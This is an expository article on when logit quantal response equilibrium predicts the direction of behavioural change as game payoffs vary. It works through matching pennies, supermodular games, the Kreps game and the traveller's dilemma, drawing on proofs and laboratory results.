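# Comparative statics in logit quantal response equilibrium: when it predicts the direction of change and when it does not

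## What logit quantal response equilibrium is and what it means to predict a direction of change

Logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) is a model of how people play games. Its players choose the action with the highest expected payoff most often, and choose other actions less often the further their expected payoffs fall below the highest. Economists use the model to explain laboratory behaviour that departs from Nash equilibrium, the standard theory. They also credit it with predicting which way behaviour will move when a game's payoffs change. Whether it does depends on details of the model.

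### Nash equilibrium and a player's own payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs that depend on everyone's actions. A player who randomises, for instance by choosing heads with probability 0.3, plays a mixed strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

Comparative statics means solving a model before and after a change in one feature of the game, usually a payoff, and comparing the two solutions. Often the question is only about the direction of change, that is, whether the probability of an action rises or falls.

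Nash equilibrium can give odd answers to that question when the players mix. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses a version of matching pennies with one adjustable payoff, X. Row wants the two choices to match (Up with Left, Down with Right) and Column wants them to differ. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
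| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Row plays Up with probability q, and Column plays Left with probability p. Row's expected payoff is (X + 1)p − 1 from Up and 1 − 2p from Down. Column's is 1 − 2q from Left and 2q − 1 from Right. For any X above −1, the game has no equilibrium in which both players choose an action with certainty, because one of them would always gain by switching. So both must mix, and a player who maximises expected payoff mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff.

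Row's two actions have equal expected payoffs when Column plays Left with probability p = 2/(X + 3), and Column's two actions have equal expected payoffs when Row plays Up with probability q = 1/2. In Nash equilibrium, X therefore affects only Column's behaviour, even though it is Row's payoff. When X rises from 1 to 9, Row still plays Up half the time, while Column reduces the probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/6, which keeps Row indifferent. In any two-player game with two actions each where both players mix, each player's probabilities must keep the opponent indifferent, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own.

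Most people would expect Row to play Up more often when Up can pay nine times as much, but Nash equilibrium does not predict this. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2002), in *The logit equilibrium*, attribute the problem to Nash players responding only to the sign of a payoff difference, not its size. They compare the situation to a market with perfectly elastic demand, where a shift in supply does not change the price. The price does move when the curves have some slope, and logit QRE adds a similar slope by letting the size of a payoff difference affect how often players choose each action.

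### Quantal responses and λ

A quantal response function is a rule that turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into the probabilities of choosing them. The idea comes from psychology. People asked which of two lights is brighter rarely err when the difference is large, and do little better than a coin toss when it is tiny. Payoffs take the place of brightness, and in the logit version the probability of action j is

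Pⱼ = exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ),

where πⱼ is the expected payoff of action j and the sum runs over all the player's actions. With two actions this reduces to P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂))), so that only the payoff difference matters.

The precision parameter λ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in payoff. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the logit response curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. If one action pays 1 more than the other, a player with λ = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time and a player with λ = 2 chooses it 88% of the time. If it pays 5 more, these rise to 73% and almost 100%. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and the player chooses every action equally often. As λ grows without limit, the logit response approaches a best response.

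λ has units. Doubling every payoff in a game has the same effect on logit choices as doubling λ, and an estimate of λ with payoffs in cents is one hundredth of the estimate with payoffs in dollars. A value of λ therefore means little without the currency unit and the stakes.

### The fixed point

The theory so far describes one person choosing between given payoffs. In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on what the opponent does, and the opponent is noisy too. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point, meaning a set of choice probabilities whose expected payoffs, when put through the quantal response functions, give back the same probabilities. They also proved that one always exists.

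In the matching pennies game with X = 9 and λ = 1, suppose Row expects Column to play Left half the time. Up then pays 4 and Down pays 0, so Row's logit response is to play Up with probability 0.98. But Column's logit response to that is to play Left only 13% of the time, not half. If Row expects 13% instead, Row's probability of playing Up drops to 0.38, which changes Column's response again. If the two keep responding in this way, Row's probability of playing Up keeps swinging between about 0.37 and nearly 1. However, there is one pair of probabilities at which each player's behavior is the logit response to the other's: Row plays Up with probability q = 0.759 and Column plays Left with probability p = 0.262. At those values Up pays 1.62 and Down pays 0.48, a difference of about 1.15, for which the logit formula gives 0.759. Column loses 0.52 on average from Left and gains 0.52 from Right,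 and for that difference the formula gives 0.262.

Solving the same game for other values of λ gives the following.

| λ | Row plays Up (q) | Column plays Left (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.172 |
| limit as λ → ∞ (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.167 |

The top row is pure noise and the bottom row is Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit QRE approaches a subset of a game's Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, and that in almost all games it also selects one of them. A choice probability can change direction as the noise falls. Here q rises well above a half and then falls back, so a Row player who chooses Up 58% of the time could be very noisy or very precise, and we need Column's choices to tell which.

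Small amounts of noise in individual choices can also move the equilibrium a long way. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, both receive the lower of the two, and the player who named the higher one pays a penalty to the other. A player always gains a little by undercutting the other, so the Nash equilibrium is the lowest price allowed, whatever the penalty. But Goeree and colleagues point out that for some penalties the logit equilibrium puts nearly all the probability at the top of the range. When one player occasionally names a high price, the other loses less by naming a high price too, which makes high prices more likely for both.

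### Where the noise comes from, and what regularity requires

Another way to derive the same model is to suppose that player i, before choosing, adds a random disturbance εᵢⱼ to the expected payoff of each action j and then takes the action with the highest total. The choice looks random to anyone who cannot see the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly, and 1/λ measures how spread out the disturbances are.

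One can interpret the disturbances as calculation errors or as tastes that the experimenter did not record. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, discuss both interpretations and add that one need not take the disturbances literally. But one must restrict the distribution of the disturbances, because otherwise QRE can match any behaviour in any game.

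Goeree and colleagues answered in 2005 by putting restrictions on the response function itself. Let Pᵢⱼ(πᵢ) be the probability that player i chooses action j when the player's actions have the expected payoffs πᵢ = (πᵢ₁, πᵢ₂, …). A regular quantal response function satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: Pᵢⱼ(πᵢ) > 0 for every action and all payoffs. Nothing is ever ruled out.
- Continuity: Pᵢⱼ(πᵢ) is continuous and differentiable in πᵢ, so a tiny change in payoffs never makes behaviour jump.
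- Responsiveness: ∂Pᵢⱼ/∂πᵢⱼ > 0. If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay put, the player chooses it more often.
- Monotonicity: πᵢⱼ > πᵢₖ implies Pᵢⱼ(πᵢ) > Pᵢₖ(πᵢ). Better actions get chosen more often than worse ones.

A regular QRE is any fixed point of such functions. Logit satisfies all four conditions whenever λ is positive. It satisfies responsiveness because the derivative of Pᵢⱼ with respect to the expected payoff of action j is λPᵢⱼ(1 − Pᵢⱼ), which is always positive.

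Monotonicity can fail even when the disturbances look plausible. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3 and normally distributed disturbances, where the disturbance has variance 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The middle option is almost never chosen, because the best one beats it nearly every time. The worst option is chosen about a quarter of the time, because its disturbance is sometimes large enough for it to beat both. (The figure given in the working paper is about a half, but the normal distribution gives about a quarter.) A worse option cannot be chosen more often than a better one if the disturbances on a player's actions are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions leaves their joint distribution the same.

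The difference between monotonicity and responsiveness matters a good deal for comparative statics. Monotonicity compares two actions within one game, so an experimenter can check it using that game alone. Responsiveness compares the same action at two different payoff levels, and observing it requires two games and some assurance that the players use the same response function in both.

In the disturbance model, the invariance assumption provides this assurance. In the notation of Haile and colleagues, the joint distribution Fᵢ of player i's disturbances satisfies Fᵢ(εᵢ | uᵢ) = Fᵢ(εᵢ) for every payoff function uᵢ, so changing the payoffs does not change the distribution of the disturbances. In logit terms, λ has the same value before and after the change. Invariance implies responsiveness. Haile and colleagues observe that the 2005 paper relied on invariance, without stating it, to derive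 properties of the disturbance model.

One reason to doubt this strong assumption is that errors may grow with the stakes. Somebody deciding about pennies is unlikely to be off by 25 cents, but somebody deciding about hundreds of dollars might easily be. In that case, an experimenter who raises a payoff also changes the noise.

Even with invariance, responsiveness is not enough to predict the direction of change in a game, because it applies only when one expected payoff rises and the others stay fixed. If the prize for an action rises, the opponent may react by making that prize harder to win, and the action's expected payoff may end up lower than before.

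### Deviation from Nash and change between games

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) claimed in *Behavioural Game Theory* that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should therefore replace Nash as the standard against which other models are judged. The much-quoted claim about direction appears in an endnote, without a count of games to support it, in a chapter mostly about rival models. In the same chapter, QRE fits three sets of matrix-game experiments slightly worse than a model in which players reason only a limited number of steps ahead. This is consistent with the claim, because a model can correctly predict the direction of deviations from Nash and still get their size wrong.

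But the claim is about which side of the Nash equilibrium the data fall on in a single game. Predicting a direction of change means comparing two games to determine whether an action becomes more or less common from one to the other. The two are easy to confuse, and the matching pennies game with λ fixed at 1 shows how they can differ.

| X | Up: Nash | Up: logit QRE | Left: Nash | Left: logit QRE |
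|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.167 | 0.262 |
| 19 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.091 | 0.181 |

Logit QRE has Column playing Left more often than Nash equilibrium does at both X = 9 and X = 19, so the deviation from Nash is upward in both games. But Column plays Left less often as X rises, so the change is downward. Inferring either direction from the other would give the wrong sign.

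For Row, QRE's deviation from Nash at X = 9 happens to equal the change in Row's QRE probability from X = 1 to X = 9, because Row's Nash probability stays at one half and Row's QRE probability starts there. Experiments on own-payoff effects often have this structure, which may be why people confuse the two.

A line of algebra covers the general case. Let n₀ and n₁ be an action's Nash probabilities in the two games, and d₀ and d₁ the deviations of actual play from them. The change in play is then

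(n₁ − n₀) + (d₁ − d₀).

Suppose QRE correctly predicts that both deviations are positive. The difference d₁ − d₀ can still have either sign, and so can the whole expression, even when the Nash prediction does not change. Predicting the direction of change requires knowing how the size of the deviation responds to the payoff, which is harder to get right.

The predicted direction of change can depend on whether λ differs between the games. If λ is 1 in the game with X = 9 but 0.1 in the game with X = 19, Row plays Up 76% of the time in the first game and 70% in the second. Row still plays Up more often in each game than in Nash equilibrium, so the claim about deviations still holds, but the predicted change has switched from a rise to a fall. A researcher who estimates a separate λ for each treatment can therefore fit either a rise or a fall.

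In the 2006 revision of their paper, Haile and colleagues reported that studies covering several treatments usually estimated the noise separately for each one, and they called the evidence on QRE's comparative statics limited. They cited the traveller's dilemma experiments of Capra and co-authors as a case where a single noise distribution accounted for the observed changes. In 2018, Goeree and colleagues described using the same QRE model for all treatments as the norm. Practice may have shifted in between, or "the same model" may in some studies mean the logit formula with λ left free. One has to check which approach was used for a given experiment, because the model predicts a direction before the data come in only if λ is held fixed across treatments or restricted in some other way.

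## Working out the direction in a game with two actions each

In logit QRE with λ = 1, Row plays Up half the time when X is 1 and 76% of the time when X is 9. Matching pennies is a small enough game that we can prove Up becomes more common with every rise in X, at every λ, rather than infer it from two solved cases. The algebra also shows how much Column's reaction reduces the change.

### Direct effect and feedback

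In expected payoff, Up's advantage over Down is (X + 3)p − 2, and Left's advantage over Right is 2 − 4q. Writing Λ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the logistic function, a logit QRE is a pair (q, p) that solves

q = Λ(λ[(X + 3)p − 2])

p = Λ(λ[2 − 4q]).

X appears only in Row's equation. The slope of the logistic function is Λ(1 − Λ), so differentiating both equations with respect to X, with λ held fixed, gives

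dq/dX = λq(1 − q)[p + (X + 3) dp/dX]

dp/dX = −4λp(1 − p) dq/dX.

The direct effect, which is Row's reaction to the higher payoff with Column's behaviour held fixed, is λq(1 − q)p. The factor p appears because Row gets the extra payoff only when Column plays Left. The factor λq(1 − q) is the slope of Row's response, which is largest when Row plays each action half the time and close to zero when Row almost always picks the same action.

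The feedback effect comes from Column's adjustment. As Row plays Up more, Column plays Left less, at the rate 4λp(1 − p), and each unit lost from p takes X + 3 units off Up's advantage. Substituting Column's equation into Row's combines the two effects:

dq/dX = λq(1 − q)p / [1 + 4λ²(X + 3)q(1 − q)p(1 − p)].

The numerator is the direct effect. Every term is positive when X is above −1 and λ is above 0, so Row plays Up more often as X rises. The denominator is greater than 1, so feedback from Column's response shrinks the effect. Feedback cannot reverse the effect, because X does not enter Column's payoffs and Column moves away from Left only to the extent that Row moves towards Up. If feedback cancelled Row's move completely, Column would have no reason to move, and the full direct effect would remain.

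For λ = 1 the numbers are as follows.

| X | Up (q) | Left (p) | Direct effect | Denominator | dq/dX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 2.00 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.637 | 0.366 | 0.085 | 2.50 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.759 | 0.262 | 0.048 | 2.70 | 0.018 |

The derivative describes small changes, but the same split works for large ones. If X rose from 1 to 9 and Column kept playing Left half the time, Row would play Up 98% of the time. Column's reaction lowers that to 76%, which cancels almost half of the increase.

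The formula also shows how the logit QRE prediction approaches the Nash prediction as λ grows. When λ is large, the numerator grows in proportion to λ and the denominator in proportion to λ², so dq/dX is close to 1/[4λ(X + 1)]. At X = 9 and λ = 5, this approximation gives 0.0050, and the exact value is 0.0049. The effect shrinks towards zero as players become more precise, but it stays positive at every finite λ. In the limit, Column's reaction cancels the whole direct effect, which gives Nash equilibrium's prediction of no change. When λ is near 0, the effect is about λ/8, which is tiny because Row hardly responds to payoffs.

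If Row and Column have different values of λ, the product of the two values replaces λ² in the denominator and the sign stays the same, as long as neither value changes with X.

Column plays Left less often as X rises, because dp/dX and dq/dX have opposite signs. Nash equilibrium also predicts this, so only Row's behaviour can distinguish the two theories' predictions about direction.

### Why logit is not needed

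Goeree and colleagues proved the same result in 2005 without the logit formula. Their Proposition 4 covers every regular QRE of this game: as X rises, the probability of Up strictly rises and the probability of Left strictly falls. Let P_U be Row's response function for Up and P_L be Column's for Left. In equilibrium,

q = P_U((X + 1)p − 1, 1 − 2p)

p = P_L(1 − 2q, 2q − 1).

Responsiveness means that each function rises with its first argument, the expected payoff of the action itself. Each function also falls with its second argument, because a player's two probabilities add up to one. Row's equation therefore makes q a rising function of p, and Column's makes p a falling function of q. A rising curve and a falling curve can cross only once, so the equilibrium is unique.

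Column's equation does not contain X, so when X rises, the new equilibrium lies on the same falling curve as the old one. There are three possibilities: q rises and p falls, q falls and p rises, or neither changes. If q fell or stayed the same, p would be at least as high as before, so Up's expected payoff would have risen and Down's would not. Responsiveness would then require q to rise, which is a contradiction. Therefore q rises and p falls.

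The argument also uses interiority, because a higher X would not change Row's expected payoffs if Column never played Left. It does not use monotonicity, which determines the level of Row's probability of playing Up, making it more than half when X is above 1 and less than half when X is below 1. The argument also assumes that the response functions stay the same when X changes.

Matching pennies lacks the structure that Schmutzler (2010) relies on elsewhere in *A unified approach to comparative statics puzzles in experiments*, but he says the direction is still easy to predict because X enters only one player's payoffs. If X enters both players' payoffs, the direction can depend on λ. Suppose Column has to pay Row's winnings, so that Column gets −X at (Up, Left) instead of −1. A higher X now makes Left less attractive to Column even if Row's behavior doesn't change. At λ = 1, raising X from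 1 to 9 lowers the probability of Up from 0.50 to 0.34. At λ = 0.1, the same change raises it to 0.56.

Proposition 4 extends to other games in which each player has two actions and the only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, points out that changing any one payoff in such a game shifts one player's response curve and leaves the other's unchanged, which is all the proof requires. With more actions, the basic axioms usually do not determine the direction of change.

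### What people do in the laboratory

The most striking evidence comes from Goeree and Holt (2001), whose subjects played the game once. Row received 40 for a mismatch, 80 for matching at (Down, Right), and 44, 80 or 320 for matching at (Up, Left), depending on the version. Column received 80 for a mismatch and 40 for a match.

| Row's payoff at (Up, Left) | Up: Nash | Up: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
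|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 13% | 16% |

(The observed percentages are all multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 people in each role.)

Subtracting 60 from every payoff and dividing by 20 turns these into the game above, with X equal to −0.8, 1 and 13. Proposition 4 therefore applies, and both players moved in the direction it predicts. Column's choices were fairly close to Nash equilibrium, but Row's were far from it except in the symmetric version.

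However, the change in Row's behaviour is too large for the simplest form of logit QRE. If both players have the same λ and care only about expected money, no value of λ takes the probability of Up above about 85% in the 320 version, or below about 35% in the 44 version. As λ increases from zero, Row at first responds more strongly to the payoff, but after a point Column's reaction moves the probability of Up back towards a half. The experiment is strong evidence for the predicted direction, but evidence against this version of the model on the size of the change. This may be because the subjects played only once, so they had no chance to learn what others do, which equilibrium assumes they know. Schmutzler notes that Goeree and Holt's explanations included a noisy model of introspection.

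Departures from Nash equilibrium are smaller in experiments where people play the game repeatedly. Ochs (1995) was the first to run games like this one, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran more. According to *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2024), people in these studies played a single game 36 to 50 times in a row and saw the results as they went. Some played against a fixed opponent and others against a new one each round. Row players still tended to favour the action with the large payoff.

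Goeree and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their 2018 primer. In their example, Row gets 10 at the favoured match, 2 at the other match and 1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Right 90% of the time. In the data, Row played Up significantly more than half the time, and Column played Right significantly less than 90% of the time. They estimated a single λ from this game and a second version with the 10 cut to 10/9, and the fitted model matched the direction of both deviations but not their exact size.

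Such a deviation is evidence of a change only when compared with play in another game. The symmetric game is the natural choice, and Goeree and Holt's subjects did split almost evenly there.

### Risk aversion

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) added risk aversion to logit QRE to explain behaviour in matching pennies games. A risk-averse player values a payoff of 320 at less than eight times a payoff of 40, so the large prize influences the player's choice less than it would under risk neutrality.

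For example, suppose Row's utility is the square root of money, rescaled so that payoffs of 40 and 80 again count as −1 and 1. The prize of 320 then corresponds to X = 7.8, compared with X = 13 in money terms. With λ = 1 on this scale, the predicted probability of Up falls from 0.82 to 0.74. Column always receives one of two amounts, so curvature in Column's utility changes only its scale.

Correcting for risk aversion improves the fit when logit QRE predicts a stronger response to a large payoff than people show. It worsens the fit for Goeree and Holt's 320 version, where Row responded more strongly than the model allows. In both cases the predicted direction stays the same, because more money at (Up, Left) means more utility there however risk-averse Row is, and Proposition 4 still holds with utilities in place of money.

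### Noise in beliefs instead of actions

So far, players have known exactly how often the opponent chooses each action but have made mistakes in responding. In Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, players always choose the best action given their beliefs, but their beliefs about the opponent are random draws, as if each player had seen a few rounds of play and reached slightly different conclusions.

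Beliefs must be unbiased, meaning that the median belief equals the opponent's true probability. They must also be responsive, meaning that if Column plays Left more often, the whole distribution of Row's beliefs about Left shifts upwards. Further technical conditions make the distributions continuous and allow any belief to occur when the opponent mixes.

In the matching pennies game, Row plays Up whenever Row's belief about Left is above the Nash probability 2/(X + 3). Raising X lowers this threshold, so more of Row's possible beliefs lie above it and Row plays Up more often. Column plays Left whenever Column's belief about Up is below a half, which happens less often as Up becomes more common. Row's curve again rises and shifts with X, while Column's falls and does not shift, so the proof of Proposition 4 applies almost unchanged.

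Suppose the log-odds of each belief equal the true log-odds plus a draw from the standard normal distribution. As X increases from 1 to 4 to 9, the probability of Up rises from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.67, and the probability of Left falls from 0.50 to 0.34 to 0.24. For the same values of X, logit QRE with λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.76 for Up.

Friedman also proved that in any single game of this type, noisy belief equilibrium and regular QRE can produce exactly the same set of outcomes. Friedman and Ward extended this equivalence to a whole family of games that differ only in X. So even if experiments confirm the own-payoff effect perfectly, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the noise is in actions or in beliefs. Other tests can distinguish the two theories, for instance multiplying all the payoffs by a constant, which has no effect in noisy belief equilibrium.

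### Asking players what they believe

To separate the two kinds of noise, Friedman and Ward asked people for their beliefs. They recruited 164 students at Columbia and Barnard, 81 to play as Row and 83 as Column. Row received X at (Up, Left), 20 at (Down, Right) and nothing otherwise. Column received 20 for a mismatch and nothing for a match. X took the values 1, 2, 5, 10, 40 and 80, which fall on both sides of the symmetric case, X = 20. The payoffs were percentage points of a chance to win $10, a standard way to reduce the influence of risk aversion.

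Nobody received feedback until the end. In the first stage, everyone played each game twice. In the second stage, 110 of the students played each game five more times against choices recorded in the first stage, and before each choice they stated how likely they thought the opponent was to pick a given action.

Beliefs were noisy. When the same person saw the same game five times, the highest and lowest stated beliefs were 23 percentage points apart on average. A person's stated beliefs predicted that person's choices, so the noise was not just careless reporting. In a model fitted to the data, removing the noise in beliefs worsened the predictions about as much as removing the noise in actions.

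Beliefs also shifted with X in the predicted direction, but they were biased. Column players in particular expected Row to choose Up overwhelmingly when X was large and Down overwhelmingly when X was small, but Row's choices stayed much closer to even. Friedman and Ward report the frequencies in an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2019.

| X | Up: first stage | Up: after stating beliefs | Left: first stage | Left: after stating beliefs |
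|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Column's behaviour largely fits the theory, but Row's fits it less well. In the first stage, Row plays Up more often at X = 80 than at X = 1, but less often at X = 40 than at X = 10, where both QRE and noisy belief equilibrium predict a rise. Row also plays Up less than half the time at X = 40, which is inconsistent with both theories.

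The biased beliefs offer a plausible explanation. At X = 40 Row played Up 42% of the time, so Left would have earned Column 11.6 on average and Right 8.4. Yet Column players chose Left a quarter of the time, apparently because they expected Row to play Up for the large prize. With Left that rare, Up was worth 10 to Row and Down was worth 15, so Row had good reason to prefer Down. In QRE, feedback cannot reverse the direct effect because Column responds to what Row actually does. Here Column responded to a move towards Up that had not happened, and the algebra does not limit the strength of that kind of feedback.

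After people had stated their beliefs, the own-payoff effect was in the wrong direction, with Row playing Up 49% of the time at X = 1 and only 38% at X = 80. Asking about beliefs seems to have caused this, because the other 54 students went through both stages without stating beliefs and their behaviour did not change detectably between the stages.

Friedman and Ward suspect that the questions made Row players think harder about their opponents. A Row player who assumes that Column chooses at random will play Up when X is large and Down when it is small, but one who expects Column to anticipate this may do the opposite. If Friedman and Ward are right, part of the own-payoff effect comes from people who notice the large prize and do not think through how Column will react to it. In QRE, by contrast, Row takes Column's reaction fully into account and still plays Up more often.

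## Recognising games whose structure guarantees the direction

In matching pennies, the feedback effect opposes the direct effect, and the proof depended on X entering only one player's payoffs. In other games, feedback reinforces the direct effect. The payoff table then shows the direction of change without the need to solve for an equilibrium, even when both players are affected and have many actions.

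### Two properties of the payoffs

Suppose two neighbouring shops each decide whether to stay open in the evening. Staying open costs 3. It brings in θ if the other shop closes and θ + 2 if both stay open, because two open shops draw more people to the street.

| | Column closes | Column opens |
|---|---|---|
| Row closes | 0, 0 | 0, θ − 3 |
| Row opens | θ − 3, 0 | θ − 1, θ − 1 |

Call opening the higher action. A shop's gain from opening is θ − 3 if the other closes and θ − 1 if the other opens. The game has two useful properties:

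- Increasing differences: raising θ never lowers the gain from switching to a higher action, whatever the opponent does. Here both gains rise one for one with θ.
- Supermodularity: a higher action by the opponent never lowers the gain from switching to a higher action. Here the gain is 2 larger when the other shop opens.

Let xᴴ > xᴸ be two actions of one player, let y be an action of the opponent, and let Δ = π(xᴴ, y; θ) − π(xᴸ, y; θ). Increasing differences means Δ never falls as θ rises, and supermodularity means Δ never falls as y rises. Both conditions must hold for each player and every pair of actions. The analyst may choose how to order each player's actions, but no ordering makes matching pennies supermodular.

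As long as θ is below 1, opening loses money whatever the other shop does, so both shops stay closed in Nash equilibrium. Raising θ from 0 to 0.8 does not change that equilibrium, but in logit QRE with λ = 1 it raises the probability that each shop opens from 5.2% to 12.4%.

With more than two actions, we need to define what it means for play to move up. The usual definition is first-order stochastic dominance, where one distribution is higher than another if, for every action, it assigns no greater probability to choosing that action or a lower one. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, use an equivalent definition, where every non-decreasing function of the action has at least as high an average under the higher distribution.

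An upward shift in the sense of stochastic dominance determines the direction of change for the top action, the bottom action and the average, but not for the actions in between. If the probabilities of a low, middle and high action change from 20%, 50% and 30% to 10%, 30% and 60%, play has shifted up, but the middle action has become less common.

### Schmutzler's theorem and its proof

Schmutzler's Proposition 1 covers finite-action games that have both properties. If invariance holds, so that θ does not affect the disturbances, and the game has exactly one QRE at every θ, then raising θ shifts each player's QRE distribution upwards or leaves it unchanged.

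The proof starts with the direct effect of raising θ while the opponent's behaviour stays fixed. For any given draw of the disturbances, a player picks the action with the highest sum of expected payoff and disturbance. Raising θ never lowers the expected payoff of a higher action relative to a lower one, so the player may switch to a higher action but never to a lower one. This is true of every draw, and each draw is as likely as before, so the distribution of choices moves up. In the example, if one shop's probability of opening stays at 5.2%, the other's rises from 5.2% to 11.0%.

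When the opponent moves some probability from a lower action to a higher one, supermodularity increases the player's expected gain from higher actions, so the player's choices move up for the same reason as before. The same holds for any upward shift in the opponent's play, because any such shift is a series of these moves. A shop that expects the other to open 11.0% of the time opens 12.1% of the time, which raises the other's probability further, and the probabilities settle at 12.4%.

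The last step shows that the new equilibrium is at least as high as the old one. It uses the set of all pairs of distributions that are at least as high as the old equilibrium. At the new θ, the players' responses to the old equilibrium are in this set, and their responses to any higher pair are at least as high as those, so the response to every pair in the set is also in the set. The responses are continuous, and a continuous function that maps such a set into itself has a fixed point there. That fixed point is a QRE of the new game, and it is the new equilibrium because the game has only one QRE.

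### What each assumption does

Without increasing differences, the direct effects can point in different directions for the two players. Feedback can overturn the direct effects if the game isn't supermodular, as in the variant of matching pennies where X also enters Column's payoff. If Up and Right count as the higher actions, that game has increasing differences, because a higher X makes Up more attractive to Row and Right more attractive to Column. But Row gains less from Up when Column plays Right, so supermodularity fails, and the direction of change depended on λ.

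Keeping the distribution of disturbances fixed matters just as much. If λ doubles from 1 to 2 when θ rises from 0 to 0.8, the probability that a shop opens falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, although opening has become more profitable.

If there are several QREs, the last step of the proof still shows that for every old QRE there is a new one at least as high, but the theorem does not guarantee that players will end up there. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) restates a theorem of Hofbauer and Sandholm that strictly supermodular games have a lowest and a highest equilibrium when players respond noisily, so one can at least compare each of these before and after the change.

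The proof does not use the logit formula, a particular value of λ, or monotonicity. The disturbances can have any joint density, and the two players' densities can differ. The noise affects the size of the change but not its direction. In the shop example, which has one QRE at every λ, the same rise in θ increases the probability of opening from 39% to 43% at λ = 0.2 and from 0.25% to 1.3% at λ = 2.

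However, the proof needs the disturbance model. The four axioms of regular QRE are not enough when a player has three or more actions, because they allow a rise in the top action's payoff to make the bottom action more likely and the middle one less likely.

An experimenter who compares two treatments only has to check increasing differences between those two values of θ, since the proof uses no others. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) makes the related point that, in optimisation problems, the standard conditions for the solution to move in one direction can be relaxed considerably when only two cases are compared.

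### The Kreps game

Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiments include a game with the following payoffs, where player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| 1 | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | θ + 50, 1.2θ + 40 |

The parameter θ appears only where both players take their highest action, so raising it can only make the highest actions more attractive. As player 2's action rises from 0 to 3, player 1's gain from choosing 1 rises from −200 to 10, then 20, then θ + 30. Player 2's gains from moving up one step at a time are −5, −15 and −280 if player 1 chooses 0, and 150, 130 and 1.2θ + 10 if player 1 chooses 1. The game therefore has both properties.

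The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 3), and one in which both players mix. None of them depends on θ. But when Goeree and Holt raised θ from 0 to 300, the share of first players choosing the high action rose from 32% to 96%, and the share of second players choosing 3 rose from 0% to 84%.

Logit QRE with λ = 0.02 on this payoff scale predicts a rise from 55% to nearly 100% for player 1, and from 6% to nearly 100% for player 2. It also gives action 2 a probability of about 70% when θ = 0. In the experiment, 68% of second players chose that action, which is not part of any Nash equilibrium.

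At λ = 0.02 the QRE is unique in both treatments, so the theorem applies. But at λ = 0.1 and θ = 0 there is more than one QRE. Player 1 almost never chooses the high action in one and chooses it 89% of the time in another.

### The traveller's dilemma

In Goeree and Holt's version of the traveller's dilemma, claims are whole numbers from 180 to 300. Both players receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays the other a penalty R. Nash equilibrium predicts claims of 180 for any R above 1. About 80% of people claimed between 295 and 300 when R was 5, and about 80% claimed between 180 and 185 when R was 180.

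Those people played once, but Capra and co-authors had earlier run the game over ten rounds, with new random pairs each round, in groups of about 10 to 12. *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, a textbook by Holt, one of the experimenters, describes the results. Claims had to lie between 80 and 200 cents, and the penalty was 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 80 cents. The researchers estimated a logit error parameter of 8.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.12 when payoffs are measured in cents. The table shows the average claim in logit QRE at that one value of λ, calculated as if claims could be any amount in the range.

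| Penalty (cents) | Logit QRE average | Observed average claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 183 | began near 180 and rose slightly |
| 10 | 174 | began near 180 and rose slightly |
| 20 | 149 | mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 25 | 133 | mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 50 | 95 | fell close to 80 |
| 80 | 88 | fell from about 120 to near 80 |

Nash equilibrium predicts a claim of 80 in every row. A single value of λ reproduces both the high claims and the sharp fall, although people reacted to the penalty somewhat more strongly than the model predicts.

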